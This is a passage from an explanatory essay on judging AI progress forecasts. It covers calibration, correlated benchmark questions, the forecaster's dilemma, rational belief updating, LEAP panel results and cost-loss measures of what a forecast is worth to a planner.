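A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the 10 percent point is above the diagonal and the 90 percent point is below it, which indicates overconfidence. A forecaster whose points all lie below the diagonal overestimates how often events happen. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found this pattern in two of the four sets of solar flare forecasts they compared.

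The diagram can change depending on how the evaluator groups the forecasts, especially when there are few of them. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use an algorithm to choose the groups, requiring that the observed frequency never fall as the stated probability rises.

### Why calibration isn't enough

The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians separate them by splitting the score:

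Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution, as meteorologists use the term, is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Dimitriadis and colleagues call it discrimination, which avoids confusion with the settling of a question. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, and the forecaster can't change it.

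In the example, 16 of the 40 events happened, so f is 0.4.

- Reliability: (20 × 0.1² + 10 × 0² + 10 × 0.2²) ÷ 40 = 0.015
- Discrimination: (20 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.3²) ÷ 40 = 0.045
- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The Brier score is therefore 0.015 − 0.045 + 0.24 = 0.21. If the forecaster had said 20, 50 and 70 percent, the reliability term would be zero and the score would improve to 0.195. Any further improvement would require better separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

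Suppose another forecaster answers 40 percent to all 40 questions, and 40 percent of the events happen. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has zero discrimination, which gives a Brier score of 0.24, worse than the overconfident forecaster's. The forecasts also don't help a planner decide which of the 40 events to prepare for.

Paleka and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. Since one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20 percent rather than 10, the second forecaster is less well calibrated, but their forecast is much more useful. The second forecaster also has the better Brier score, but only slightly, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

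### Ranges that are too narrow

For numerical forecasts, the simplest calibration test is coverage, the share of results that fall inside the stated ranges. About eight in ten results should fall inside a forecaster's 80 percent ranges. A forecaster can easily manipulate coverage by giving eight extremely wide ranges and two extremely narrow ones. Recording where each result fell in the forecast distribution is more informative. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's results should spread evenly from the 1st percentile to the 99th. If most results are above the 80th, the forecasts were too low, and if they cluster at both ends, the ranges were too narrow.

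An evaluator can sometimes detect overconfidence before any results arrive. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, given as 90 percent ranges. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the ranges for this question were so narrow and so scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them.

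If the readers had been calibrated, about 90 percent of their ranges across all the questions would contain the answer. Coverage of at most 50 percent on one question wouldn't rule that out, since coverage could be higher on others, but Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question. The readers of one website aren't a sample of AI experts, and the exercise can't identify which readers were wrong. Still, its result holds whatever AI turns out to do, so nobody can blame it on an unusual year.

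### One advance, many benchmarks

Most calibration tests need results from many questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that each question shows only whether an event happened, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70 percent forecast from a poor 60 percent one. By a standard calculation, an evaluator needs about 180 questions to detect the difference four times out of five.

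That figure assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. When OpenAI announced o3, the best reported scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both jumped, so forecasters who hadn't expected the advance were wrong about both benchmarks for the same reason.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose there are n forecast errors with the same variance σ², and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

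m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 questions and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number of questions is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 20 questions | Effective number, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
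| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A common claim is that some group "systematically underestimates" AI progress. Suppose that 16 of 20 benchmark results come in above the group's median forecasts. If the questions were independent and the group had no bias, at least 16 results would come in above the medians about six times in a thousand. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, this would happen nearly one time in four, so it would be weak evidence of bias.

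The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody can work out the true correlation from one year of results, because a single year of surprisingly fast progress looks just like a permanent tendency to forecast too low. Surveying more people doesn't help, since their forecasts are all scored against the same results.

Repeating the exercise in different years does help. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a year and none between years, three annual surveys of 20 questions each are equivalent to about 5.7 independent questions, three times as many as one survey. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, and say the forecasts must also be made on different dates. Otherwise one event can affect every period.

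In the AI Digest survey for 2025, five of the six results on benchmarks and revenue were above the median forecast. But with a correlation of 0.5, six questions provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. *AI 2027* also made forecasts for 2025, and by its authors' own grading, they predicted too much progress. The year's results therefore can't support a claim that AI forecasters in general are too cautious.

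However, a confident miss still counts against forecasters when their questions are correlated. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold, which it went on to win. That miss is evidence against their calibration even if their other three misses on AI add almost nothing to it.

### Judging forecasters only on surprises

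A forecast's result is weaker evidence of calibration if somebody picked the question because the answer was surprising. People tend to check forecasts after a shock, when they look for whoever predicted it or failed to. After the financial crisis of 2008, the press celebrated the economists who had warned of it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though a higher court later acquitted them.

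If people judge forecasters only when something extreme has happened, forecasters do best by always predicting something extreme. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, they simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part, and compared different ways of forecasting them.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
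|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 to the predictable part | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The forecaster who always adds 2.5 is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes were so high mostly because the unpredictable part happened to be large. Nobody could have foreseen that, so only a forecaster who always aims too high comes close.

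Selecting forecasts by their outcomes makes good forecasts look biased. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) uses the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and asks whether its demand forecast was too low. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts will look too low on the days when the shop sells out. Similarly, forecasts of AI progress will look too cautious to anyone who checks them only after a breakthrough, and too bold to a sceptic who collects only the predictions that failed.

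Evaluators can avoid this problem by selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome, for example by taking every event that a person called at least 80 percent likely and counting how many happened. Someone who has announced every year that AGI will arrive within twelve months would then get at most one hit, and a miss for every other year. The weighted CRPS, which scores every case but gives more weight to high thresholds, also restores the correct ranking of the simulated forecasters, with scores of 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575 (lower is better).

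The near tie between the first two suggests that the weighting discards much information. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecaster. The dilemma also disappears when outcomes are easy enough to predict, because the best forecaster then scores best even on extreme outcomes.

### Testing revisions before the outcome is known

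Many AI questions won't resolve for years, but an evaluator can already examine how the forecasts have changed. If a rational forecaster expected to raise a probability next month, they would raise it now. Their next change should therefore be zero on average, whatever the earlier changes were. One direction can still be more likely than the other, as long as the less likely change is larger.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add a test of how much a forecaster's probabilities move. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability, so it is greatest at 50 percent and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

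For example, the probability that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25 percent, with an uncertainty of 3/16 (0.25 × 0.75). If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16 (0.25²). If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, a total movement of 5/16 (0.25² + 0.5²). Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

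Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasts move too much when people overreact to news or forget what they already knew. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes that looked like noise.

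A single forecaster's record can fail the test if it swings enough. For someone who starts at 50 percent, total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5 percent of the time. If that person then keeps switching between 30 and 70 percent, their total exceeds that level after thirteen switches. But a single record can't show that a forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, which has a small chance of happening each day. His chance of winning rises slightly with every day that passes without one, so a rational forecast can rise slowly for months.

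The best-known revisions in AI forecasting may have been rational, even though the forecasters could have noticed that their dates kept getting earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for the "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five. As in the politician's case, if forecasters for "weakly general AI" thought that progress might stall in any given year, each year without a stall would be a good reason to bring the date forward a little.

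The published Metaculus date is also a median, and a rational forecaster's median can move predictably. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to 2030 and 40 percent to 2050, and will learn tomorrow which is right. The median is 2030 today and will be either 2030 or 2050 tomorrow, with an expected value of 2038, so the forecaster expects it to rise by eight years. The mean is 2038 today, and its expected value tomorrow is also 2038. But even a series of means can fail the movement test only if the evaluator also knows how uncertain the forecasters were, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of means could come from a rational forecaster with wide enough uncertainty.

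A better test uses a fixed event, such as weakly general AI arriving by the end of 2030. The evaluator would read the event's probability from each saved copy of the Metaculus distribution and apply the coin-toss rule to them. A rise from 10 to 60 percent would be mildly suspicious. A rational forecaster who starts at 10 percent can reach 60 at most one time in six, or the event would happen too often for 10 percent to have been right.

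Even this test treats the Metaculus crowd as a single forecaster, although new members keep joining and old ones stop updating their forecasts. The crowd's forecast may shift because its membership changed, even if nobody changed their mind.

### What LEAP has found so far

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, reduces that problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and asks for written reasons as well as numerical forecasts.

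The median forecast of an expert panel doesn't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Connacher Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If variation means variance, a range based on the whole panel would be roughly 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's range. A planner who consults only one expert would therefore underestimate the uncertainty, even if that expert reported their own honestly.

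In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The superforecasters should have moved earlier if they could have foreseen this change, but the data can't show that they could, because there was only one revision and everybody had seen the same nine months of news.

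Few of the panel's forecasts have been tested yet, and the two clearest cases concern programming. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the 2026 question will resolve at 33 percent or more, and concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

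The result is weaker evidence of AI's real ability than the gap between 33 percent and 14 suggests. A reader's comment on the announcement pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent. The forecast was still much too low, because the question asked for the best score by any model, and the experts should have allowed for a lucky one.

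The other case is METR's 80 percent time horizon. In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours and asked what the longest horizon would be by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

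The question can't be given a final score until it closes at the end of the year. The expert and superforecaster medians are close to what a 1.5-hour horizon would reach by December if it doubled every seven months, METR's older estimate. That may be a coincidence. Doubling every four months instead would give about 6.4 hours.

The panel also forecast when the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Starting from the Mythos result, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled every seven months. All three medians would then be too late, but an evaluator who counted this as a separate error would mostly be counting the panel's earlier underestimate twice.

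LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon both measure programming, and the same models drive the results on both. The Institute also drew attention to them because the results were striking, and selecting cases this way creates the forecaster's dilemma. Together with the tournament's misses, these results make it likely that these groups have been too cautious about AI benchmarks in recent years, but they can't show how large or lasting the bias is. A fairer test would take every LEAP question about 2026, including those with unremarkable results, and report the percentile at which each result fell.

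### From short-range to long-range forecasts

Nobody knows whether forecasters who are well calibrated about AI over the next year are also well calibrated over the next decade, because so few long-range forecasts have resolved. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found a near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates. This doesn't answer the question, because it shows only that forecasters who were accurate in the short run disagreed about the long run, and some of them may still turn out to be right.

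There are good reasons to doubt that calibration on short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones. Someone who expects time horizons to double every seven months, when they actually double every four, will underestimate them by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 35 after four. A range wide enough to cover the error in the first year can be far too narrow by the fourth. Long-range forecasts also depend on things that hardly affect next year's benchmark scores, such as whether governments restrict AI or investors stop paying for larger data centres.

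Poor calibration on short-term forecasts should therefore lower trust in a forecaster's long-term forecasts more than good calibration should raise it. An evaluator can learn a little more by grouping the forecaster's ranges by how far ahead they look. If the 80 percent ranges contain the result eight times in ten at six months but only five times in ten at two years, the forecaster's ten-year ranges are probably much too narrow.

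## Measuring what a forecast is worth to a decision

Scores for accuracy, skill and calibration don't account for what a precaution costs a particular planner or how much it would save. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) criticizes the scores researchers commonly use for flu forecasts on this basis, because they can rank models but aren't designed with decision-makers in mind. Weather researchers have worked on the problem since the early twentieth century, and their simplest model applies to AI forecasts with little change.

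### The cost-loss model

Suppose an event would cause a planner a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent the whole loss. A planner who takes the precaution pays C whether or not the event happens, while one who doesn't loses L only if it happens.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

If the event has probability p, taking the precaution costs C for certain, and doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or in other words when

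p > C/L

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the planner's probability threshold for acting. A precaution that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 10 is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 20 percent.

Two sensible planners can therefore make opposite decisions from the same forecast. If the forecast probability of a new kind of AI-assisted attack is 10 percent, a bank should pay for a defence that costs 2 percent of the damage it would prevent, but a small charity should not if the same defence would cost 50 percent of what it stands to lose.

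In practice the ratios are often low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates from studies of real weather decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These users should act on probabilities that most people would treat as a "no". A forecaster who publishes only a yes or a no has chosen a single probability threshold for all users.

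In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) compared the value to users of a single detailed weather forecast with that of probabilities from 14 coarser forecasts, which took a similar amount of computing. One day ahead, the probabilities were worth more to most users, though not to those with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. Five days ahead, they were worth more to nearly all users. Zhu and colleagues attributed this partly to users being able to choose the probability at which they act, and partly to the set of forecasts better separating predictable days from unpredictable ones. Only the first reason obviously applies to AI forecasts, but it is enough to make "40 percent by 2028" more useful than "probably not by 2028".

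### Relative economic value

To find out what a forecast was worth, an evaluator adds up what the planner would have spent by following it and compares the total with two others. One is the cost of the best fixed policy, meaning the cheaper of always taking the precaution and never taking it. The other is the cost with a perfect forecast, when the planner pays C only if the event is really coming. Relative economic value is the saving from the forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

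relative value = (cost of best fixed policy − cost with forecast) ÷ (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect forecast)

As with a skill score, a perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast that saves nothing over the best fixed policy gets 0, and one that does worse than that policy gets a negative value. The European weather centre ECMWF advises users to go back to the fixed policy if the value is negative.

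In an invented example, an agency decides in ten comparable cases whether to fund extra cyber defence. The defence costs 2 and prevents a loss of 10 if a threat appears, so the agency funds it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 20 percent. The threat appears in two of the ten cases. Forecaster A gives 18 percent in those two cases and 1 percent in the other eight. Forecaster B gives 30 percent in those two and in four others, and 5 percent in the remaining four. A's Brier score of 0.1346 is slightly better than B's 0.1350.

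| Policy | Cases funded | Spending on defence | Losses from the threat | Total cost | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fund | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Always fund | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Follow A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follow B | 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Perfect forecast | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A's probabilities never reach 20 percent, so the agency never funds the defence and suffers both losses. B raises four false alarms but catches both threats, which saves the agency 8, compared with 16 for a perfect forecast. The upper limit on the value of information is therefore 16, the most the agency should pay for any forecast of these ten cases.

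The example shows B at its highest relative value. Richardson proves that relative value peaks for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, which is 20 percent here. At that ratio, always acting and never acting cost the same, so a fixed policy helps least. The peak value equals the hit rate (the share of events that the user prepared for) minus the false alarm rate (the share of non-events that the user prepared for). The agency following B prepared for both threats and for four of the eight cases without a threat, so B's value is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

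Away from the peak, a decent forecast may be worth very little. WMO's made-up rain forecaster has a relative value of 0.06 for the user who loses 10 when caught unprepared, because taking the precaution every day costs that user only slightly more than following the forecast.

### Taking a forecast at face value

A separated the two dangerous cases from the eight safe ones perfectly, and the agency would have spent only 4 if it had funded the defence whenever A went above 10 percent. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, distinguish what a forecast is worth at face value from its potential value, the most it could be worth after its probabilities are corrected. A's value is 0 at face value and potentially 1. Correcting B wouldn't help this agency, because B gave the same 30 percent to two real threats and four false ones.

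An evaluator should credit A with the potential value only if the agency could have known the correction beforehand. Zhu and colleagues met this standard by working out their corrections from forecasts for February and testing them on April to June. The Australian research centre CAWCR warns that users may get less than the potential value if conditions change or if they chose their threshold from too small a sample, and both are serious problems with AI forecasts. An agency that had followed A for only ten cases, including two threats, would have little reason to treat "18 percent" as "certain". The face value is therefore the right measure of what A was worth to the agency, while the potential value is a reason to keep following A's forecasts and check whether the pattern lasts.

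B's result is also fragile. If one of the two threats had appeared in a case where B gave 5 percent, the agency would have spent 12 on defence and lost another 10. B's relative value would have been −0.125 instead of 0.5.

### Murphy diagrams

An agency with a different threshold might have preferred A. A Murphy diagram shows this by plotting the loss from following a forecast at every possible threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) named the diagram after Allan Murphy, who had drawn similar ones in the 1970s.

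To draw the curve, set the loss L to 1, so that a user with threshold θ pays θ for the precaution. The curve shows how much more that user spends per case than with a perfect forecast. A false alarm wastes θ. A miss wastes 1 − θ rather than 1, since even a user with a perfect forecast would have paid θ for the precaution. Correct decisions waste nothing, and a lower curve is better. These are the curves for A and B:

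| Threshold θ | Loss following A | Loss following B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.8θ | 0.8θ | Equal |
| 1% to 5% | 0 | 0.8θ | A |
| 5% to 18% | 0 | 0.4θ | A |
| 18% to 30% | 0.2(1 − θ) | 0.4θ | B |
| Above 30% | 0.2(1 − θ) | 0.2(1 − θ) | Equal |

At the agency's threshold of 20 percent, the losses are 0.16 for A and 0.08 for B. Multiplying these by ten cases and a loss of 10 gives 16 and 8, the extra losses from using A and B instead of a perfect forecast. A is better over a wider range of thresholds, but B's advantage between 18 and 30 percent is larger, so their advantages almost cancel out.

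They almost cancel in the Brier score too, because that score is an average over users. If the forecaster gave probability p and the event happened, every user with a threshold θ above p did nothing and wasted 1 − θ. If the thresholds are evenly spread, adding up that waste from p to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. If the event didn't happen, every user with a threshold below p took the precaution and wasted θ, which adds up to p²/2 from 0 to p. Each total is half the Brier score for that case, so the area under a Murphy curve is half the average Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the vertical scale so that the area equals the score itself.

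The skill score has a similar meaning. Richardson notes that if users' cost-loss ratios are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the Brier skill score measured against the long-run frequency equals the share of possible savings that those users would make together. In the cyber example, answering 20 percent every time would give a Brier score of 0.16. A and B both have skill scores of about 0.16 against that baseline, so users with evenly spread ratios would get about 16 percent of the possible savings from either forecaster.

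But real users' cost-loss ratios are probably not evenly spread. If they were, half of users would pay more for a precaution than half the value of what it protects. The weather decisions Richardson lists all have ratios between 0.01 and 0.125, where A is the better forecaster. The average can also be far below the value to some users. In his example, forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred about 2 percent of the time, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but the users who benefited most got a relative value of about 0.6.

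The logarithmic score gives more weight to users with extreme thresholds. The weight at θ is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 1 percent counts about 25 times as much as one of 50 percent. Lower scores are better, and A is clearly ahead with 0.351 against B's 0.404. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the rule treats small differences between small probabilities as very serious, a value judgment he found unacceptable. A planner who can guard against a disaster at little expense might accept that judgment.

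A single user's gain from a better forecast may also differ greatly from the improvement in its general score. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) tested Google DeepMind's AI weather model against ECMWF's leading set of forecasts. The largest improvements on the CRPS, a general score, were often between 10 and 30 percent. For an agency that could prepare relief supplies for an extreme heatwave at a twentieth of the cost of being unprepared, the model's relative economic value was 1.9 times that of ECMWF's forecasts.

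### When one forecast is better for everyone

If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no user in the cost-loss model has a reason to prefer the other forecaster. The first forecaster then does at least as well whichever proper score the evaluator picks. The curves are straight lines between the probabilities that the forecasters stated, so an evaluator comparing A and B needs to check only at 1, 5, 18 and 30 percent, and just below each of them. The ranking changes at 18 percent, so neither forecaster is better for every user.

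One set of forecasts sometimes does beat another at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues compared forecasts of American recessions by a panel of professional forecasters with those of a statistical model based on interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the panel had the lower loss at every threshold when forecasting the current quarter. This may be because panel members had access to news from within the quarter that was not available to the model. Theory supports this explanation, since a forecaster who has all of another's information plus more, and uses it ideally, is at least as good for every user. An employee at an AI company who has seen unreleased results might have a similar advantage over outsiders, but only if they interpret the results without bias.

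More often the curves cross. In an artificial data set with ten forecasters and 21 world events, only three of the 45 possible pairs had a clear winner. A few outcomes can move a curve, so differences may also be due to chance. When Ehm and colleagues compared two surveys' inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, the curves crossed, but the differences were within the margin of error at every threshold. Results for AI forecasts will usually be less certain, because those forecasts cover fewer and more closely related questions.

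### Testing the model's assumptions

The cost-loss model assumes that the precaution works completely. Zhu and colleagues relax this by splitting the loss into a part that the precaution prevents and a part that it doesn't, and using only the preventable part to calculate the threshold. If the cyber defence stops 80 percent of the damage, the preventable loss is 8 and the threshold rises from 20 to 25 percent. The agency still funds the defence in B's six cases, but it also loses 2 in each real attack, so its total cost is 16 and B's relative value falls to 0.33. If the defence stops only 60 percent, the threshold rises to 33 percent. B's forecasts never reach that threshold, so the weaker defence makes them worthless to this agency.

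A false alarm may also cost more than the precaution. Suppose the agency loses some credibility each time it funds a defence and no threat appears, so that a false alarm costs 3 instead of 2. In Richardson's general formula, the threshold for acting is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the amount a correct precaution saves. Here that is 3 ÷ (3 + 8), or about 27 percent. The agency would still act on B's forecasts, but their relative value would halve to 0.25.

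Using the best fixed policy as a baseline assumes that the planner knows how often the event happens. Weather services have decades of records, but an agency facing a new AI capability may have none. Suppose the defence costs 1, so that always funding it costs 10 and never funding it costs 20. Following B would cost 6, which gives B a relative value of 0.5 against always funding, the best fixed policy. But if the agency would have done nothing without a forecast, B saved it 14 of the 18 that a perfect forecast would have saved, or 78 percent. Both figures are useful if the evaluator states which baseline each one uses and has evidence of what the agency would have done without a forecast.

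Many plans involve more than two options. In *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) criticise relative economic value for handling only yes-or-no decisions by users who are indifferent to risk, and propose a more general measure. A simple rule is enough for some decisions about amounts, including some about how much capacity to build. If a planner pays C for each unit of protection and loses L for each unit of shortfall, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that the cheapest level on average is the quantile at 1 − C/L. A planner with a unit cost of 2 and a unit loss of 10 should buy enough to cover the 80th percentile of the forecast. The pinball score for that percentile measures what the forecast is worth to this planner.

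Other planners divide a budget among several possibilities. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) shows that a form of the logarithmic score corresponds to the expected returns of someone who bets on each outcome in proportion to its forecast probability. A research funder who spreads grants across several views of AI progress resembles this bettor more than the agency with its single defence.

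The most important assumption in the cyber example is that the agency is indifferent to risk. The 20 percent threshold minimises average cost over many cases, but the agency may dislike one loss of 10 more than five payments of 2. Richardson suggests asking the user to choose between paying for the precaution and taking some chance of the full loss. If the agency has no preference between paying 2 for certain and facing a 15 percent chance of losing 10, its threshold is 15 percent, and A's 18 percent would lead it to fund exactly the right two cases. Measured by the agency's own preferences, A's relative value would rise from 0 to 1, while B's would stay at 0.5. A modest dislike of risk therefore reverses the ranking, and Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk.

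Lecture notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a catastrophe may have a probability below the cost-loss ratio and still ruin the user when it happens. A good long-run average doesn't help an organisation that doesn't survive the first loss.

### When the loss is catastrophic or poorly known

Planners usually know the cost of a precaution much better than the loss it would prevent, so the table changes only the loss. The forecasts, the outcomes and the cost of 2 are the same as in the cyber example.

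| Loss L | Threshold | Cost following A | Cost following B | Best fixed policy | Relative value of A | Relative value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 10 | 10 | 10 (never fund) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20 | 12 | 20 (either) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 20 | 20 (always fund) | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 20 | 20 (always fund) | 0 | 0 |

At a loss of 50, A is as useful as a perfect forecaster, while B is useless because even its lowest probability, 5 percent, is above the threshold. At a loss of 1,000, neither forecaster is useful because their probabilities are always above the threshold of 0.2 percent, so the agency should fund the defence every time without consulting them.

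When the loss is catastrophic, a forecast helps only if it gives some cases a probability below 0.2 percent, low enough to justify skipping the precaution. It would take about 1,500 independent cases with such forecasts, none followed by the event, to show with 95 percent confidence that the true frequency was below 0.2 percent. No record of AI forecasts is nearly that large, so the case for a cheap precaution against a catastrophe usually has to rest on the size of the loss.

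The size of the loss is often a guess too. Suppose the agency's analysts think an attack would most likely cost 5, but see a 10 percent chance that it would cost 500. If the agency uses the most likely figure, its threshold is 40 percent and it never acts on either forecast. The average loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500, or 54.5, which gives a threshold of 3.7 percent. The average is the right figure for a planner who wants the lowest average cost, provided that the size of the loss is unrelated to the forecast probability. At the 3.7 percent threshold, A becomes the ideal forecaster and B triggers funding in all ten cases. This result depends almost entirely on the 10 percent chance of an extreme loss, which is probably the number the analysts know least about.

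In this example, underestimating the loss is far more dangerous than overestimating it. If the agency assumes 10 when the truth is 1,000, following A costs it 2,000. If it assumes 1,000 when the truth is 10, it funds everything and spends 20, only 8 more than if it had followed B. This is a decent argument for leaning towards high estimates when precautions are cheap. The argument is weaker when applied to many threats at once, because an agency that assumed a loss of 1,000 for every conceivable threat would soon run out of money. Zhu and colleagues also point out that some losses, such as deaths, can't be expressed fully in money. Richardson's method of asking for preferences avoids the need to put a price on such losses, but an agency still has to decide how much risk to life it will accept.

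### Choosing what to report

Relative economic value is the most direct measure when an evaluator is judging forecasts for one planner. The planner should write down C, L and their attitude to risk before the outcomes are known, in the same document as the resolution rules. Otherwise the evaluator can rate A anywhere from useless to perfect by changing the loss.

Published AI forecasts seldom have only one user. A ministry, an insurer and a chip maker may all read the same estimate, and none of them is likely to publish what its precautions cost or how much damage it fears. Ehm and colleagues recommend Murphy diagrams when there are many users or their costs are unknown or confidential. A general score is also appropriate for studying the forecasters themselves. The Brier score is useful here because its weighting is public and simple, although few populations of users match it. Where most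 precautions cost little compared with the losses they prevent, adding the logarithmic score reduces the risk of favouring a forecaster like B, who does worse at low thresholds. Richardson recommends reporting several measures unless the evaluator knows the users' costs in detail.

Evaluators should publish every stated probability next to its outcome, whichever scores they choose. Readers who know their own costs can then work out in a few minutes what the forecasts would have been worth to them, without revealing those costs.

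## Judging a plan whose forecast missed

Relative economic value is an average over many comparable decisions, but a review usually concerns a single plan that went badly. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise, and it did. Suppose a health agency and a transport agency had both relied on that forecast, and each would lose 10 if it was unprepared for the rise. Preparing would cost the health agency 2, so its threshold for acting was 20 percent and it prepared. The transport agency would have had to spend 4, so its threshold was 40 percent, and it did nothing and lost 10.

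Both agencies chose the option that was cheaper on average at 30 percent, but only the transport agency is likely to face an inquiry. The inquiry should consider three questions separately: whether the forecast was reasonable given what people knew at the time, whether the plan was right given the forecast, and whether better information could have arrived before the agency had to commit.

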